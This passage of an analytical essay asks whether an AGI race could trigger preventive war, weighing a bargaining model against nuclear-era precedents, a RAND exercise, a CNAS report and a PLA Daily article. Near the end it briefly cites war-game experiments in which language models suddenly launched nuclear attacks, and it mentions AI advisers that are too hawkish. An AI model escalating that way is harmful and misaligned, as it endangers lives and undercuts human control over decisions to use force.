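The model barely covers the last of these variables, since it assumes that the stronger state will always drive the hardest bargain it can. A state that expected its rival to be more generous would have less reason to fight, so promises of restraint could matter even if they did not slow the shift in power.

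Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger increases if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. It falls if AI spreads slowly, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up. Clark concludes that much depends on whether national leaders come to see AGI as world-changing. This is a problem for people who do see it that way, because convincing a government of AGI's importance could also persuade it to attack. Clark acknowledges the problem but does not claim to solve it. Mueller's advice not to oversell AGI is a partial answer.

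The model treats war as all or nothing, whereas bombing data centres would probably only delay the leader. If a state lost 10 points for each year it was behind, a three-year delay would be worth 30 points to it. If it would lose 1,000 points in a general war, a 3% chance of starting one would cancel the whole benefit. Dispersing and hardening sites, as Burdette and Demelash recommend, would shorten the delay and make a strike even less attractive.

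In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because everyone would know sooner where they stood. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the main danger. He forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and he expects competitors to cut more corners as the stakes rise.

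The preventive-war model supports Brundage on speed, since a sudden shift in power is harder to compensate for than a gradual one. It also supports Kreps on openness, because a state that can see its rival's progress is less likely to attack over a breakthrough that has not happened. A slow, visible transition would therefore be safest, but competition tends to make AI development faster and more secretive.

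### Why the leader might be the attacker

Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, though a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about "preventive attacks", a broader term than the original's "preventive war".

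A state with a monopoly on AGI is also in decline if its rival is about to catch up, even though it appears to have less to fear. The table compares two cases. In the first, the rival's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 20% when the leader gets AGI. In the second, the leader's chance will fall from 80% to 50% when the rival gets it too. The other figures are the same as before.

| Possible attacker | Its cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best possible peace | Decision |
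|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, before the leader has AGI | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.37 | Wait |
| Rival, before the leader has AGI | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Attack |
| Leader, before the rival has AGI | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Wait |
| Leader, before the rival has AGI | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Attack |

Both states expect to lose 30 percentage points, and each attacks only if war would do it little enough harm. The leader is more likely to meet that condition because it has AGI to help it plan the attack and limit the retaliation. It also knows from experience what AGI can do, whereas a state without AGI has to rely on forecasts. A rival that is behind may be able to steal the technology or follow the leader instead of attacking, but neither option helps a leader preserve a monopoly.

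The leader has no reason to attack, however, if it expects its advantage to grow. A state whose AI is improving itself faster than its rival's becomes safer by waiting. The leader is most tempted to attack when its monopoly is valuable but temporary, for example because the rival has stolen its methods and needs only a few more months to catch up. It might then prefer sabotage to open war.

Against a nuclear power, if Fearon is right about deterrence, even a leader with AGI would find that war was never cheap enough.

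### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was in roughly the position that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. It alone had atomic bombs, and it expected a hostile rival to build them. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that, if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it could threaten them. President Truman's government never attempted such a strike.

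One reason was that the bombs could not have won the war. The United States had only nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not bring about surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into western Europe. In the model's terms, p was low and c was very high.

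American officials also thought they had more time. On 1 July 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one two months later, ending the American monopoly before most officials felt any urgency. A government that wanted to protect an AGI monopoly could miss its chance to act just as easily, because it would have to judge a rival's secret work from outside.

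Support for preventive war became more public after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The administration disowned the speech, and a week later Truman said that Americans did not believe in preventive war. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of that year, had already rejected a surprise attack, arguing that it would probably fail and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

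The comparison is reassuring about war, but less so about sabotage. Truman had no quiet way to set back the Soviet programme from a distance. A state with AGI might be able to damage a rival's computing sites without sending soldiers, and its leaders might not think of this as war.

### Thoughts of bombing China's nuclear programme

American officials came closer to a preventive attack in the early 1960s, when China was about to test a nuclear bomb. President Kennedy was so worried that in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested.

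Robert Johnson, a member of the State Department's policy planning staff, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. The United States might also fail to find all the important sites, and China could rebuild those it lost. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, though they were willing to reconsider if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium rather than the plutonium the Americans had expected, so an attack on the plants they thought most important might have missed the source of its material.

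In August 1969, five months after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Americans made clear that they would object. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks followed. Historians disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered a strike or was mainly trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and a strike that left a few weapons intact could have brought nuclear retaliation as well as a long war with a country of about 800 million people.

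Robert Johnson's argument is important for AI because he persuaded officials that the Chinese bomb mattered less than they feared, without claiming that the attack was impossible. An adviser who told a president in 2027 that a rival's AGI would not be decisive would be making a similar case with much weaker evidence, since nobody has seen how AGI affects the balance of power.

### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

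On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, believed that Iraq would use it to make material for bombs. He acted then partly because Iraq was about to fuel the reactor, and bombing it after that could have spread radiation over Baghdad. He also faced an election three weeks later and did not trust his opponents to act if they won. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had opposed the plan. But Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little in return, and all the Israeli aircraft returned.

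It is less clear whether the attack made Israel safer. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons programme before 1981, and that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined one in secret. Its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors dismantled the programme. An attack on a state's AI project could similarly turn a commercial effort into a hidden military one.

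Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. Its government called the attack pre-emptive, although the American director of national intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran did have a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which needed little further enrichment to reach the level usual in bombs. The attack had also become less risky because Israel had destroyed many of Iran's air defences the previous October and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally Iran relied on to deter such an attack.

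The United States joined the attack on 22 June, dropping 14 of its largest conventional bombs on two underground enrichment sites. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, and Iranian officials reported more than 1,000 dead in Iran. American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months in an early intelligence report to as much as two years in a later Pentagon statement. International inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later, so even a successful strike may have to be repeated.

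A government can also start a preventive war over a threat that does not exist. After 11 September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they could attack. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because of chemical, biological and nuclear programmes that turned out to have ended years earlier. Inspectors had been looking for factories and stockpiles, which are easier to recognise than the abilities of an unreleased AI model.

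In these nuclear cases, the states that attacked already had nuclear weapons (though Israel has never acknowledged having them) and their targets did not. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an advantage than to stop a rival from gaining one. The support is modest because the attackers were also stronger in other ways. The United States and the Soviet Union held back when the target was a great power. A war between the United States and China over AGI would resemble those cases far more than Osirak.

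Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* offers military strategy as another explanation for why some declining states attack. In 12 shifts of power among great powers between 1860 and 1945, war was likely if the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, which relies on rapid movement to win quickly. Power tended to shift peacefully if the state planned to wear the enemy down through attrition. The pattern held in a large majority of the cases, but the sample is small, and a state that already wants war may choose its strategy to fit that aim.

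His result suggests that AI could increase the risk of war, even without changing who would win, if it led a government to expect a quick victory. A cyber weapon that seemed able to shut down a rival's data centres overnight would have this effect. The government might be mistaken, since generals planning a short war have often been wrong.

### What players recommended in RAND's exercise

Historical cases show how leaders thought about bombs, whose effects they broadly understood. RAND has tried to find out how officials might think about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players had to advise the American president. One person led the discussion as the national security adviser.

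The exercise had two turns. Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted direct government support.

Players struggled to judge whether either claim was true. A large budget, for instance, would be poor evidence of a coming breakthrough, since Amazon's infrastructure plans for 2026 cost even more. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Many of their recommendations were domestic, such as more investment, looser energy regulations and access to classified data for AI companies.

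The players' willingness to take risks depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first state to get AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response and recognised that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures to do so. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

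These results support Mueller's view that beliefs matter more than facts, because every group had the same intelligence reports. They don't show how likely a strike is, because players knew that no one would die if they were wrong, and China's moves were scripted, so nobody had to deal with a Chinese response. The players' readiness to skip normal procedures is still worrying, because those procedures are how a government would discover that a company's claim to have AGI was mistaken.

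### Stokes's options for stopping China

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS goes further than the RAND exercise in describing what the United States might do if China were ahead. Many readers learned of it through headlines about bombing data centres, which overstated his recommendations.

None of CNAS's nine recommendations is to bomb Chinese data centres. The closest are the scenario exercise and the preparations to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI. Another is to set up diplomatic channels on AI with China and allies. Air strikes appear only as the last option in Stokes's ranking for a state that is behind.

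TechRadar presented those options as advice to the American government. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* was closer to the original, describing scenarios for which Washington should prepare. It also quoted Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". That is true, but China might not limit its response to conventional munitions. Stokes recognised this problem and wrote that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war when choosing targets and weapons.

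The criticism still needs an answer, even though the press exaggerated. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be reckless to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. His objection applies to all preventive attacks, since they punish a state for something it has not yet done. TechRadar asked how the United States would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Supporters of the contingency planning could reply that an exercise is a good way to find such problems before a crisis, and might well convince officials that a strike would fail.

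Stealing the technology would be much less dangerous. In the model, theft raises q, because a state with a copy of its rival's AGI does not fall as far behind. If preparations for theft raised the state's later chance of winning from 10% to 30%, the best possible peace would be worth 0.46 instead of 0.28. That is more than the 0.40 the state could expect from war, so it would wait. A credible plan to steal AGI could therefore reduce the pressure to bomb, as long as the other side did not treat the theft as an act of war.

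Publishing such plans can add to Chinese fears of an American attack, however. Global Times called the talk of strikes on civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It pointed out that the founders of CNAS included Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated policy on the region at the White House, and warned that the think tank's ideas could become official policy. It did not mention that the report's list of recommendations did not include strikes. For a Chinese official who already thinks conflict is likely, the report is further evidence that Washington would use force, and that belief is one of the four variables that make a preventive attack more likely.

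### How Chinese officers have written about AGI

Some Chinese military writers have considered whether AGI would reward the side that strikes first. On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published a full-page article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu had been a major general and was chief designer of the armed forces' first large-scale computer war-gaming system.

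The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", but Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation. They wrote that AGI would do far more than improve existing weapons, because it would speed up scientific progress in general. On the battlefield, they expected fast swarms of autonomous weapons to make attack easier and defence harder. The best defence would then be to strike first, which would increase the risk of war.

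Rong and Hu accepted that AGI could prevent some wars by giving leaders more accurate information about their enemies. But they thought it could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. Countries might deploy AGI weapons before they worked properly, and armies with no experience of such weapons could easily overestimate what an enemy's would do. Rong and Hu also mentioned experiments in which language models playing a war game suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They wanted people to keep control, and named guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI as one of the most urgent tasks.

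Their argument is more about pre-emptive attacks than preventive ones. They were thinking about weapons so fast that the side attacked might have no time to respond, and they did not propose bombing another country's laboratories to keep it from getting AGI. A Chinese government that accepted their reasoning might therefore tolerate American progress in peacetime but become very dangerous in a crisis, when it feared that the United States was about to use its weapons.

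The article is limited evidence of official thinking. PLA Daily's editors check that articles fit the party's positions, but this one appeared in a discussion forum and did not set out doctrine. It also did not start a visible debate. During 2025 and 2026, Chinese military writers turned mostly to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. The government's AI plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but did not aim for a lead in frontier AI.

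RAND researchers share Rong and Hu's concern that AI could give leaders bad advice. They examined six ways in which AI might cause a major war, including decision-support tools that are wrong or too hawkish, and concluded that none was likely to do so directly. Leaders usually try to contain a crisis, nuclear weapons make them cautious, and people still check AI recommendations. Those checks would weaken if governments came to believe, as Rong and Hu feared, that the side that paused to check would lose.
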